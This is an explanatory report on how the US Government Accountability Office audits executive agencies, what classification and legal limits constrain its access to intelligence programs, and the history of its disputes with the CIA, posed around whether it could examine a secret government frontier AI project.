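# How Congress's auditors and technical experts get access to classified programs, and whether they could examine a secret frontier AI project

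## What is the GAO, and how does the US government keep programs secret?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US executive branch for Congress. Its auditors examine most government spending, from Medicaid to the F-35 fighter, and some hold high-level security clearances. If the government ran a secret project on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and Congress wanted someone of its own to check it, GAO would be the obvious choice. Its auditors' access would depend on how GAO does its work and how the executive branch decides who may see a secret program.

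### An auditor that belongs to Congress

Congress created GAO in 1921 through the Budget and Accounting Act and called it the General Accounting Office until 2004. It sits in the legislative branch, outside the chain of command of the departments it audits. The 1921 act empowered GAO to examine how agencies receive, pay out and use public money. In 1970 Congress added a power to evaluate the results of government programs. GAO frequently relies on both powers, according to its 2017 *Congressional Protocols*, a guide to what members of Congress can expect from it.

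The Comptroller General heads GAO and serves a single 15-year term. According to GAO's web page *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, a commission of ten senior members of Congress from both parties recommends at least three people, the president typically nominates one of them, and the Senate votes. The post is currently vacant, Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since 30 December 2025, and the president has nominated Eric Ueland, from the White House budget office, as Rosenberg reported in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (2026).

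For fiscal 2026, GAO had an appropriation of $811.9 million and money for the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff, according to Brown's (2026) testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Other receipts and supplemental funds brought the total to about $903 million. The budget has been flat since 2024 while costs have risen, so the staff is shrinking. Even the increase Brown requested for fiscal 2027 would pay for only 3,210 people. Congress has not yet settled that budget. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would grant the $860 million Brown requested and a House committee's bill that would cut GAO's budget by 25 percent. The bills differ because of a dispute over GAO's findings that the White House has broken budget law.

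In fiscal 2026, GAO issued 663 reports and other products, made 1,173 new recommendations and did work for 93 percent of the full committees of Congress. According to Brown, mandates and requests from Congress take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources. GAO gives first priority to mandates, which are instructions in a statute, a resolution or a committee's report. It then takes requests from party leaders and from the chair or senior minority member of a committee, followed by requests from individual members. The Comptroller General may also start a review without a mandate or request, but GAO reserves only a limited share of its resources for such reviews.

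GAO also considers which committee has jurisdiction over the program. A science committee member who asks about an intelligence program, for example, is therefore likely to face questions about jurisdiction.

An audit can be a financial audit or a performance audit. In a financial audit, auditors check whether an agency's financial statements are accurate and whether the money went where the records show. GAO audits the consolidated accounts of the whole government every year, relying on other auditors' work for the individual departments. In a performance audit, auditors examine whether a program works and whether its managers run it well. GAO learned at the CIA that access to accounts need not bring access to programs. Hinton, testifying to the House for GAO in *Central Intelligence Agency* (2001), said that GAO's auditors had checked CIA payments for about a decade before they proposed,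 in the late 1950s, to examine the efficiency and effectiveness of the programs behind the payments. The CIA agreed, but restricted what the auditors could see.

For a secret AI project, a financial audit could establish that the money for computing equipment was spent as intended. It would take a performance audit to find out whether the project's security was adequate, or whether anyone had tested the model properly before using it.

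### How an ordinary audit runs

GAO's *Installation Maintenance*, published in August 2026, is a typical GAO report. It covers the upkeep of the Defense Department's more than 700,000 facilities, where the maintenance backlog has reached $285 billion. Reviews of this kind follow a set procedure, which GAO describes in its *Congressional Protocols* and, for the agencies under review, in the companion *Agency Protocols* (GAO 2019).

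A GAO review begins with a letter from a member of Congress to the Comptroller General, unless Congress has mandated the review. GAO generally accepts or declines the request within ten business days. If it accepts, it estimates when staff will be available, which may be immediately or several months later. Reasons for declining include a lack of legal authority, a shortage of staff and work already under way on the same issue. The auditors generally meet the member's aides within 20 business days of the review's start to work out what the member needs to know.

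GAO sends the agency a notification letter that gives the subject, the source of the request, the main questions and, where possible, the places the auditors expect to visit. GAO expects a first formal meeting, the entrance conference, within 14 days of asking for one. Before auditors visit a site, GAO sends the agency a form listing the auditors' clearances and background investigations, where these apply.

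Then the auditors ask for records and talk to officials. Afterward, they hold an exit conference to discuss the facts and their implications with the agency. The agency generally has between 7 and 30 days to comment on a draft. GAO includes the substance of those comments in the report, along with its assessment of them. The member of Congress who requested the report may delay its public release for up to 30 days. GAO normally releases reports mandated by Congress immediately.

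GAO cannot make an agency adopt a recommendation, but the law requires the agency to state what it has done or plans to do in response. GAO follows up and generally keeps the status of each recommendation in a public database. It also makes recommendations to Congress, such as letting the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury to help stop payments to dead people. In December 2020 Congress passed a law allowing this for three years. Brown testified that the Treasury calculated the shared records had helped it catch, stop or recover $109 million in mistaken payments in 2024. Congress has since made the arrangement permanent.

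Such follow-through is fairly common. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, by March 2026 Congress and the agencies had fully addressed about 72 percent of the 2,148 items GAO had raised since 2011 in one series on programs that duplicate each other.

Classified reviews differ from this routine in several ways. GAO will normally tell anyone who asks, including reporters, who requested a review and what it covers, but not when the review is classified. Officials of the audited agency go through the draft and mark what must stay secret, and recommendations they consider classified do not appear in the public database. The agency therefore has a lot of influence over what the public learns, though GAO can still give Congress a classified version. A more basic problem is that the process starts with a request from a member of Congress, and very few members may know enough about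 a secret project to make one.

### The layers of secrecy

The executive branch classifies secrets first by how much harm a leak would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes three levels: a leak of Confidential information would "cause damage" to national security, a leak of Secret information would cause "serious damage", and a leak of Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The agency where the information originates sets its level. To see the information, a person generally needs a clearance at that level or above, which the government grants only after a background check.

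A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to all intelligence material. Intelligence agencies keep some of it, especially anything that could expose a source or a method of collection, in separately controlled compartments. This material is called Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, and a Top Secret clearance with access to it is written "TS/SCI." Someone with TS/SCI is eligible for access to compartments but must still be admitted to each one separately. House rules bar aides in members' personal offices from getting SCI clearances.

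A special access program applies much the same idea to a whole program. Its managers limit access more strictly than the classification level alone requires, typically by keeping a list of the people admitted. The Defense Department runs some of its weapons development this way, and the government does not publicly acknowledge the existence of some of these programs.

Information about nuclear weapons has a separate secrecy system, based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 rather than the president's orders about classification. Under the act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon or produce the material for one is secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for this information. The higher one, Q, corresponds roughly to Top Secret, and the lower one, L, to Secret. If the government housed an AI project at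 one of the department's weapons laboratories, an auditor might well need a Q clearance in addition to TS/SCI.

The rules also restrict where classified material can be stored and discussed. House staff may store Top Secret and special access material only in a room that security officials have certified as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). In the Senate, nobody may discuss anything above Secret in a senator's personal office. People therefore have to go to a particular room to read about a secret program, often without the colleague whose expertise would help most.

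### Why a clearance is not enough

None of these clearances gives its holder a right to see any particular document. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs most classification, the holder must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know," meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires that specific information for an authorized government task. An auditor with every clearance on the list may therefore still have to convince the officials under audit that the audit justifies access.

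GAO ran into this repeatedly at the CIA. Hinton testified that many GAO staff already had the clearances they needed to review intelligence, and that the CIA's refusals had nothing to do with the material's classification level. Officials refused when they thought a request implied oversight of their agency. In one review, of classified computer systems across the government, GAO asked only for basic information on the number and nature of the CIA's systems. The CIA declined, saying that such information belonged to the congressional bodies that oversee intelligence. This is GAO's account, and it dates from before the Director of National Intelligence issued new rules on GAO's access in 2011. Still, fear of leaks does not easily explain the refusal, because GAO had asked for so little and many of its staff already had the necessary clearances.

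The CIA meant the two intelligence committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which dates from 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which dates from 1977. The law requires the president to keep both committees informed of US intelligence activities. For certain covert operations, however, the executive branch may at first notify only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee.

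The executive branch also has its own auditors. An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to its head and to Congress. Since 1989, the CIA has had a statutory inspector general, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. GAO's auditors have to persuade the CIA to let them in. The inspector general does not, but reports directly to the CIA's director.

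## What does the law entitle GAO to see, and where does the right stop?

GAO's powers come mainly from five sections of title 31 of the US Code, the part of federal law that deals with public money. None of the five completely bars GAO from the intelligence agencies. But the Justice Department has maintained since 1988 that a separate law bars GAO from intelligence information, and GAO has never accepted this.

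### What GAO may audit

Section 712 contains GAO's original power to investigate the use of public money. In 1970 Congress added the power, now in section 717, to evaluate any "program or activity the Government carries out under existing law."

Section 3523 also lets GAO audit every agency's financial transactions unless another law specifically provides otherwise. Section 3524 covers unvouchered spending, for which an official signs a certificate instead of producing the usual receipts. The CIA has spent money this way. Staats (1975), then the Comptroller General, told a House committee that the FBI also had money for confidential emergencies, which the attorney general accounted for by certificate alone. At that time a certificate generally prevented GAO from auditing the spending.

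The General Accounting Office Act of 1980 changed this by allowing GAO to audit unvouchered accounts, with exemptions for intelligence. As Hinton explained, the president may exempt sensitive foreign intelligence and counterintelligence transactions. CIA spending "of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature" is exempt if the agency's director certifies it, without any action by the president. The two intelligence committees may review the exempt transactions. Hinton pointed out that the CIA's unvouchered account covers only part of its funding, so the exemption does not remove the whole agency from GAO's authority.

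### The right to records

Under the original 1921 act, all departments had to give the Comptroller General the information he required about their powers, duties, activities, organization, financial transactions and methods of business. McClanahan (2022), who runs a public interest law firm specializing in national security, quoted this rule in testimony to a House subcommittee. Section 716(a) now contains nearly the same list and has no general exemption for secret programs. GAO must keep the information as confidential as the head of the agency has to.

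Other laws protect the CIA's secrets. One requires its director to prevent unauthorized disclosure of intelligence sources and methods. Another exempts the agency from laws requiring it to publish or disclose its organization, its staff's names or their salaries. Hinton argued that, except where unvouchered spending is concerned, neither prevents GAO from getting information, because giving information to GAO is an authorized disclosure. Staats had taken a similar view of a secrecy law for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He thought it barred GAO from publishing what it found there, but not from looking. These are GAO's interpretations of its own powers, and the word "disclosure" leaves some room for a different view. GAO's duty of confidentiality makes its interpretation more convincing, since showing a staff list to a cleared auditor is very different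 from publishing it.

For almost sixty years GAO had a right to records but no express power to go to court over them. The 1980 act supplied one, which is now in section 716 too. If an agency refuses to hand over a record, the Comptroller General can, after certain preliminary steps, ask a federal district court to order its release. However, section 716(d) lists three kinds of record for which GAO may not sue:

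- records relating to activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence
- records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO
- records of internal deliberations or law enforcement that an agency could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, if the president or the White House budget director certifies that releasing them could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government"

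These exceptions limit only GAO's ability to sue. Hinton said explicitly that they do not change GAO's basic right of access under section 716(a). In GAO's view, the CIA breaks the law if it withholds a foreign intelligence record that GAO needs for an audit, but GAO cannot sue to get the record.

Such a right still has some value. An official who wants to cooperate can do so lawfully, and a congressional committee can cite a legal duty when it presses an agency that has refused. But the agency can keep refusing for as long as it is willing to tolerate the pressure.

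The exceptions also differ in how easily the executive branch can use them. To block a suit over internal deliberations, the president or the budget director must sign a certification and send it to both GAO and Congress. Foreign intelligence records need no individual certification. Hinton referred to Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence work, for the meaning of the terms. GAO's power to sue therefore depends heavily on a secret program's purpose. If the Energy Department ran a frontier AI project as scientific research, the intelligence exception would not obviously apply. But GAO would lose its power to sue over the project's records if the president designated the same work as foreign intelligence.

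The exception for records covered by another statute applies only if that statute specifically exempts them. Agencies have sometimes refused GAO access without such an exemption. In a letter to two senators, GAO (2010) wrote that the Department of Health and Human Services was denying it access to a national database of newly hired workers because the statute on the database did not list GAO among those entitled to the data. GAO answered that it already had a clear right to agency records, and that courts presume Congress does not repeal one law by implication when it writes another. The dispute over intelligence also centers on how much to infer from Congress's silence.

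### The Noriega request

That dispute began on 23 June 1988, when GAO sent a request about General Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. GAO wanted to find out whether US policymakers paid enough attention to evidence that foreign leaders were breaking the law, and Noriega was to be the first case study. GAO planned to examine how agencies had gathered information about him and how officials had used it in decisions on Panama. It was interested in intelligence files, law enforcement files and records of internal deliberations.

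According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), officials met with GAO to try to narrow the request, but GAO declined. The council then asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether the council had grounds to refuse. In *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), the office replied that it did, because GAO had no authority to review foreign policymaking and, in any case, no right to intelligence information.

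### Is foreign policy a "program or activity"?

The department regarded GAO's other investigative powers as financial auditing powers. The Noriega study went beyond financial auditing, so GAO had to rely on section 717 and its phrase "program or activity." In the department's view, the words "under existing law" limit that phrase to what the government does under a statute. It argued that "existing" suits statutes, which may lapse, better than the Constitution. It also cited a 1970 House report, which described the purpose of these evaluations as helping Congress judge whether programs were achieving "the objectives of the law." Because the president conducts foreign policy under the Constitution and GAO's letter named no statute, the department concluded that GAO had no program or activity to evaluate.

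GAO set out its own interpretation the following year, when the department blocked another review on similar grounds. Congress had asked GAO to check whether agencies had properly answered requests for documents about the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In a letter to the department, GAO (1989) argued that, apart from a few exceptions the Constitution requires, section 717 covers any activity the government carries out under existing law, whether or not a particular statute created it.

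The department's view is most plausible for a decision such as recognizing a foreign government, where the president acts on constitutional authority and there may be no statutory program to evaluate. The argument about the word "existing" is weak, because the Constitution is existing law too. The House report is somewhat better evidence, but it describes what Congress mainly wanted from GAO and does not clearly mark the limit of what GAO may do.

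Even if the department was right about foreign policy, its argument would not keep GAO out of the CIA. Congress created the CIA by statute in 1947 and funds it through appropriations, which are also statutes. The department acknowledged that a request tied to the laws on foreign aid or arms sales would have been a harder case. It noted in a footnote that many people regard intelligence gathering as a form of diplomacy, and so as part of the president's own powers, but it based its conclusion about intelligence on a different law.

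### Are the intelligence committees the only channel?

That law dates from October 1980 and requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed. At the time of the opinion, it was section 413 of title 50. The Department of Justice concluded that Congress meant to get confidential intelligence only through these committees. If so, GAO could not get any of it, whatever its rights under title 31.

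The department relied on what politicians had said about the law, and did not quote any words in section 413 that make the committees the only route. When President Carter signed the law, he called it "a comprehensive system for congressional oversight of intelligence activities." Senator Jacob Javits had complained that about seven committees could get into a "wrestling match" with the executive branch, and welcomed a simpler arrangement that would reduce the risk of leaks. A Senate report said the agencies would now report to two committees instead of seven.

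GAO replied in detail in a 2006 report on how the government shares information about terrorism. It agreed that Congress had wanted to simplify oversight, but found nothing in section 413 or its legislative history that made the procedure exclusive or shut out other interested committees or GAO.

GAO's argument is stronger, though the history the department cited is good evidence that Congress wanted fewer people to receive intelligence secrets. If any committee with a claim to jurisdiction could send GAO into the CIA and then read the results, some of the wide access that Congress wanted to reduce would return. That concern is much weaker when an intelligence committee asks for the audit, since GAO would then be working for the committee Congress chose to oversee intelligence.

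The history is much weaker evidence that Congress meant to take away GAO's rights. The remarks are about who should receive the executive branch's reports, and Congress could excuse the CIA from briefing seven committees without exempting it from audits. None of the passages the department quoted mentions GAO. A "comprehensive" system is not necessarily exclusive, and Carter's description of the law is poor evidence of what Congress intended.

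The order of events in 1980 also counts against the department. Congress passed the General Accounting Office Act in April, six months before the oversight law. The act barred suits over foreign intelligence records, so Congress evidently expected GAO to ask for such records and sometimes be refused. The act also expressly provided for the intelligence committees to review the transactions that GAO could not audit. It would be strange for Congress to work out these details in April and then abolish GAO's access in October without mentioning it. A later statute can override an earlier one, and the department claimed that the October law "extinguishes whatever authority GAO might otherwise possess" over intelligence information, but it did not explain how this fits with the exception for intelligence records that Congress had just written.

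No court has settled the question. The opinion is legal advice from one part of the executive branch to another, and GAO cannot easily get a judge to review it because the law bars GAO from suing over foreign intelligence records. GAO has looked to Congress instead. In *Intelligence Reform*, Walker (2008), then Comptroller General, supported a Senate bill under which no law would limit GAO's access to the intelligence agencies unless it did so in specific words. Only the intelligence committees or the leaders of Congress could have requested audits of the most sensitive subjects, such as covert action. Walker described the bill, which Congress did not pass, as reaffirming powers that GAO already had.

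Agencies have relied on the opinion to withhold information far less sensitive than the Noriega files. In 2009 the FBI refused to tell GAO about vacancies in its Counterterrorism Division. According to GAO, FBI officials argued that these jobs fell under the national intelligence budget and were therefore outside GAO's authority. The Department of Homeland Security cited the opinion when it withheld standard operating procedures from a review that was not about intelligence activities. These refusals go well beyond the reasoning of the 1988 opinion, which concerned "confidential intelligence information." Vacancy numbers are personnel statistics, and GAO had long reviewed personnel matters at the FBI.

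The opinion described a further limit, executive privilege, the president's constitutional power to withhold some information from Congress and the courts. The privilege is strongest for national security secrets, but it is not absolute. The department accepted that the executive branch should try to meet Congress's legitimate requests as fully as it can without doing harm. It did not need to decide how the privilege would apply to the Noriega files because it had already concluded that GAO's request failed under the statutes.

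### Three requests to the CIA

Suppose a House committee with jurisdiction asks GAO to look into three hypothetical matters at the CIA: a cloud-computing contract, a tool for analyzing intelligence, and a payment that only the director has certified.

For the cloud contract, the committee wants to know whether the CIA is overpaying to use a company's computers. GAO's authority looks solid because the contract involves public money, the CIA pays for it with ordinary vouchers, and section 716(a) gives GAO a right to the contract and the invoices. The department's argument about foreign policy doesn't apply, since buying computing power is not diplomacy. Walker listed acquisition and information technology among the basic management functions that GAO could evaluate at intelligence agencies. However, the auditors might have trouble finding a standard to apply, because the law exempts the CIA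 from many of the usual spending rules.

It is less clear whether GAO could sue for the records. The CIA could argue that the computers support foreign intelligence, so records about them "relate to" an intelligence activity. GAO could answer that an invoice for data storage relates to administration. If the CIA's interpretation were correct, the exception would cover almost everything the agency buys.

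The CIA might also claim that the contract supports secret operations and should have the same protection as unvouchered spending. Staats told the House committee that the agency's director made a similar claim about some vouchered spending in 1959, and that GAO agreed to work within that limit for a trial period. But the exemption Hinton described covers only spending the director certifies.

The analysis tool is an AI model that reads intercepted messages and drafts assessments for the CIA's analysts. The committee asks how the agency tested the tool's accuracy. On GAO's interpretation, the tool is part of an activity under existing law, and GAO has a right to the test results. But these records relate to foreign intelligence much more directly than an invoice does, so GAO could not sue for them. The CIA could also cite the 1988 opinion and offer the results only to the intelligence committees.

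A refusal would be likely. Hinton testified that the CIA would not meet GAO even to discuss the general process and criteria behind its formal estimates of missile threats. Officials at three other departments told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate. McClanahan noted that the Director of National Intelligence's 2011 rules on GAO's access generally withhold information on "analytical techniques" from GAO audits of core intelligence work. Congress would want to know about a secret AI project's testing, but GAO could not enforce its right to the test results in court.

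The last request concerns a $2 million payment to a foreign company. The director has certified it as confidential, and the committee wants to see what the CIA received for the money. GAO has no right to these records. Section 3524 exempts the payment from audit, and Hinton acknowledged that the CIA's unvouchered account is also an exception to GAO's right of access. The auditors could not check whether the payment needed to be confidential. If the CIA had paid the same company with an ordinary voucher, GAO would have had a right to the records. So if a CIA director bought chips for a secret AI project and certified the spending as confidential, GAO could not audit the purchases or claim a right to the records, though the intelligence committees could still review them.

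## Why did GAO stop auditing the CIA?

GAO began trying to audit the CIA's performance in January 1960 and gave up in July 1962. The CIA has since released many of both sides' letters and memos from the time, along with GAO's report on the attempt. These documents show fairly clearly that the audit failed because the CIA ran its secret operations and its ordinary administration through the same offices and would not let the auditors examine those offices properly.

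### The agreement of 1959

GAO staff had been checking intelligence spending on site since August 1946, the year before Congress created the CIA. According to GAO's *Report on Review of Selected Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961), they looked at vouchers to see whether payments were legal and raised doubtful ones informally with CIA officials. They sent no reports outside the agency.

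By the late 1950s GAO was auditing other agencies in a way close to today's performance audits. In May 1959 Comptroller General Joseph Campbell proposed doing the same at the CIA in a letter to Paul Kilday, who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee on the agency. Staats later summarized the letter for Congress. Campbell thought the voucher checks should stop, and he promised not to evaluate the intelligence work itself.

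Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, agreed in October to a broader audit, provided it excluded sensitive operations and the ordinary vouchered spending that supported them. Campbell accepted these terms for a trial period but warned Dulles that he would reconsider the whole effort if the limits kept GAO from achieving anything worthwhile.

GAO and the CIA had understood their agreement differently. Samuelson, who directed GAO's audits of civilian agencies, and his colleague Eugene Pahl met in April 1960 with Colonel L. K. White, the head of the CIA's support services (Samuelson 1960). Samuelson believed that GAO could study the organization and procedures of the entire CIA, and that only its checks of transactions were limited to vouchered spending. White replied that the CIA had always intended to keep GAO out of the clandestine services and any support work done for them.

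White suggested that GAO audit the analysts instead, since it could see perhaps 99 percent of their work. Samuelson did not want to start there, because he was trying to find out whether GAO could audit the agency as a whole. White warned that if GAO insisted on auditing the support offices, his officials would constantly have to raise the "red flag."

White also wanted GAO to use only three or four auditors and not to replace them. He pointed out that the White House budget office managed with two or three people. Those budget officials had more access than GAO would get, which the CIA explained by saying that they belonged to the executive branch.

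### What the auditors could not see

The CIA had three main parts. The Plans Component ran espionage and covert operations, and GAO had no access to it. The Intelligence Component collected information openly and wrote reports. The Support Component handled money, supplies, transport and personnel for the whole agency.

The Intelligence Component was mostly open to GAO, except for a center for photographic intelligence, but the auditors found it hard to audit. About 90 percent of its spending paid for people who used their own judgment to decide which foreign information to collect and use. One division went through about 5.5 million pages of foreign publications a year, and an auditor could hardly tell whether the staff had picked the right ones.

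The Support Component looked more promising to audit, but the restrictions hampered GAO most there. Its accountants kept four basic books for vouchered money, and the CIA withheld two of them. One was the register of cash receipts, which would have shown where the money came from. Congress hid the CIA's funds in other departments' budgets, and GAO could not see even the letters in which the appropriations chairmen told the CIA how much it would get.

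GAO had little more access to the CIA's purchasing. In one period the CIA signed 330 contracts with private contractors, worth about $5.8 million, but GAO could hope to review only about $1.4 million worth. Many of the purchases open to it were of office, housekeeping and janitorial supplies. The auditors could not inspect the CIA's stores. They could look at some of the inventory records, but the CIA would choose which, so they could not know whether it had held back records that showed problems.

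GAO would normally have relied on the CIA's own auditors, but they spent about 90 percent of their effort on clandestine activities, and GAO could see only those of their reports and working papers that disclosed nothing sensitive. It could see none of the inspector general's work.

According to GAO's *Central Intelligence Agency Audit* (1962), GAO officials told John Bross, the CIA's comptroller, in June 1962 that their audits usually produced significant findings in financial, property and personnel management. The CIA did not separate the part of this work that served secret operations from the rest, so GAO could not audit most of the rest either. An agency with a secret AI project could create the same problem by running classified and unclassified work on the same computers with the same staff.

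### Was the audit worthless?

The trial did turn up some waste. The CIA was paying the Library of Congress to publish two indexes of Soviet and East European publications. Of roughly 2,400 copies distributed in December 1960, about 2,000 went to outside libraries and research organizations, including several in the Soviet Union. GAO thought the Library should pay for this from its own budget. The CIA reviewed its needs and decided to phase out its support for the East European index.

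The auditors also found that the CIA was paying for State Department employees who spent part of their time on other State Department work. In fiscal 1959, that other work took up about 34 of the 278 staff-years charged to the CIA. GAO concluded that the arrangement circumvented Congress's intent.

Both findings came from the Intelligence Component, which GAO considered an unproductive place to audit. Dulles also told Campbell in May 1961 that GAO's reviews had been helpful and had led to corrections, so "worthless" is too strong a word for the audits. Campbell's test was stricter: whether GAO could keep producing evaluations useful to Congress year after year. By June 1962 his auditors had covered nearly everything the CIA would let them see, and Samuelson did not believe they could meet that test.

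In *General Accounting Office Draft of First Portion of Report* (1961), the CIA's acting deputy director for support complained that GAO's draft ignored the steps the agency had taken to help. Before 1960 GAO had seen only the vouchers in a single division. Now, he wrote, it had free access to the open activities of every support and intelligence office except the photographic center. GAO's final report acknowledged these steps in nearly the same words as the complaint. Access had widened, as the CIA said, but it was of little use where the CIA withheld records of open activities because they also covered secret ones.

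### Who ended it?

On 16 May 1961 Campbell told Kilday and Dulles that GAO planned to stop auditing the CIA. The next day Dulles asked to discuss continuing the audit on some scale. On 18 May Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected strongly, arguing that even a limited audit of the CIA's open accounts would serve a purpose. Campbell kept a small program running for another year.

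At the June 1962 meeting Bross asked how much access GAO would need. GAO ideally wanted to see everything, but its auditors thought they could do a reasonable job with full access to the CIA's administrative work, including work that supported sensitive operations. The CIA did not grant this. On 18 July Vinson wrote to Campbell that the CIA's restrictions were necessary and that the agency had strengthened its own comptroller and internal auditors. He accepted GAO's withdrawal.

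GAO also agreed to keep helping the CIA protect its secrets after the audits ended. If the CIA's director had certified the spending on a contract, GAO would call off its field auditors at the CIA's request. GAO would also provide contacts through whom the CIA could get GAO officials' opinions without those officials learning who was asking.

William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, later insisted in a letter to Staats that GAO alone had decided to stop. The letter is in a file of CIA papers that opens with Walker's (1977) *Guidelines for Providing Information to the House Appropriations Committee Surveys and Investigations*. Colby's claim is literally true, and both Dulles and Vinson asked GAO to stay, but under the restrictions that made it want to leave.

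### The CIA's case for secrecy

In the same letter, Colby defended the restrictions as part of his legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. An agent in a hostile country, he wrote, could lose his freedom and sometimes his life if anyone learned who paid him. Foreign intelligence services cooperate on the understanding that the CIA will hide even the fact that they do. Some Americans who openly share what they know with the CIA do so only if it promises never to identify them. Even an ordinary-looking payment could therefore reveal one of these relationships.

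Colby wrote while Congress was considering a much stronger audit. Senator William Proxmire had introduced a bill to let the committees overseeing intelligence order GAO to audit the agencies' accounts and operations, even where the CIA's director had certified the spending. In *Letter to Honorable Abraham A. Ribicoff from W. E. Colby*, a draft addressed to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill, Colby (1975) argued that sources would be frightened off by what they imagined auditors could see. He added that even a return to the old, limited audit might make the public think GAO was reviewing everything. He suggested that Congress could ask GAO to evaluate the CIA's internal auditing instead.

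The argument is strong for the names of agents and foreign partners, but GAO had already accepted in 1959 that it would not see the certified spending that protected them. The argument is harder to judge for the access GAO wanted in 1962. Auditors who could examine all of the CIA's contracts and personnel records might well have come across companies and people whose help the agency had promised to hide.

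But the CIA was already letting a few outsiders see this kind of material. According to GAO's 1961 report, cleared staff from the White House budget office reviewed detailed requirements throughout the agency. White had cited them as an example of how few people such work needed. A GAO team that was just as small and stable would not obviously have been more dangerous than the budget office's; the difference was that it would have worked for Congress.

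The Pike Committee, the House select committee that heard from Staats in July 1975, recommended giving GAO full audit authority over intelligence. Congress did not grant it.

### GAO tries again, cautiously

Staats described a mixed record to the committee. In 1974 Senator Charles Percy had asked GAO to find out how much the government spent on police, investigative and intelligence work, and how many people it employed to do it. GAO sent a questionnaire to 173 agencies and offices. Some, including the CIA and the NSA, refused to take part, and most of these referred GAO to the congressional committees that oversaw intelligence. The CIA also withheld information from two other GAO reviews that year, one on cutting off funds to Turkey and one on former oil company officials in government jobs.

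But two reviews at the CIA went very well. A House Armed Services subcommittee had asked GAO to check how the agency was disposing of some businesses it owned. The auditors had ordinary security clearances but no special intelligence clearances, and Staats reported "excellent cooperation." It probably helped that the request came from the subcommittee responsible for the CIA.

The NSA had been more welcoming from the start. Its director asked for an auditor in 1955, and GAO had kept one there permanently since then. The auditor mostly checked vouchers and did a little work on procurement, which was not the kind of audit GAO had wanted to do at the CIA. But the auditor could settle doubtful payments with NSA officials on the spot, and by 1975 the two agencies were discussing whether GAO could also review how the NSA managed its computers.

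GAO had reached a compromise with the FBI. It selected domestic intelligence cases at random, and the bureau wrote summaries for the auditors instead of showing them the files. GAO then asked to compare a random sample of the original documents with the summaries, after the FBI had blacked out informants' names. The FBI's director and the attorney general refused, so GAO could not verify that the summaries were accurate.

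By 1978 the dispute had reached GAO's work on weapons. According to *GAO Compartmented Clearances*, a paper from that year in the CIA's files, GAO had been analyzing weapons systems for the armed services and appropriations committees for about a decade, work that usually required intelligence. In *Letter to the Honorable Stansfield Turner from Elmer B. Staats* (1978), Staats raised the matter with the CIA's new director and pointed out that the secretary of defense was responsible for supplying the information. In *Letter to Honorable Elmer B. Staats from Stansfield Turner* (1978), Turner agreed that GAO should have access to compartmented intelligence when Congress had requested the inquiry. He wanted to approve access case by case, for a limited time and for as few people as possible.

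GAO also restricted its own staff. *Requests for Intelligence Information*, the Comptroller General's instructions from 1978 or soon after, distinguishes intelligence "activity," meaning the agencies' work, from intelligence "product," such as a finished report on a foreign missile. Auditors could generally ask about activity only if a committee chairman had specifically requested it or the agency had agreed. They could ask for product more freely, but not to judge its "accuracy, adequacy or quality." They also had to agree with the agency on how they would use it in a report, and if they could not, the Comptroller General would raise the matter with the agency's head.

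These rules probably made it easier for GAO to get the intelligence it needed for its weapons reviews. They also meant that GAO would not normally check the quality of that intelligence.

### The missing uranium

Agencies could obstruct a GAO audit by withholding information. The CIA and FBI did this when GAO investigated whether uranium had gone to Israel from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In a letter to Representative John Dingell, GAO (1979) said that both had refused to provide files it considered vital. The CIA's director had cut off information in December 1977 after a newspaper article on the subject. The attorney general withheld the FBI's files on the grounds that the bureau's own investigation was still open.

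GAO finished its report anyway. It had told Dingell's staff to expect a mostly unclassified one. In June 1978 an FBI official did not object to the report as too sensitive, and in August the Justice Department's Criminal Division found nothing classified in it. But by late October the CIA and the FBI had changed course and decided that the report had to be classified to protect intelligence sources and methods. The FBI wanted all of it kept Secret, though large parts came from the Energy Department or GAO's own research, and some of the information had already appeared in a newspaper.

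GAO believed it could argue that the executive branch's classification orders technically did not bind it. It followed them anyway, because agencies would otherwise stop giving it secrets. It also had no power at that time to sue for the files.

### From 1987 to 2001

Senator John Glenn introduced a bill in July 1987 to clarify GAO's authority to audit the CIA. Congress did not pass it, and in 1988 the Justice Department issued an opinion against GAO.

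In 1994 the CIA's director tried to narrow GAO's work further, including its audits of intelligence programs at the Defense Department. An internal CIA memo from that year lists the GAO reviews that had drawn the CIA's attention. GAO had begun two on its own initiative, one on the reorganization of defense intelligence and one on the funding of classified intelligence programs. Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had requested another, on agreements with foreign partners about intercepted communications.

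GAO wrote to several key members of Congress for help and then began negotiating a written access agreement with the CIA, but the talks failed. Hinton testified in 2001 that GAO afterward dealt with the CIA case by case and made "a conscious decision" not to press for more.

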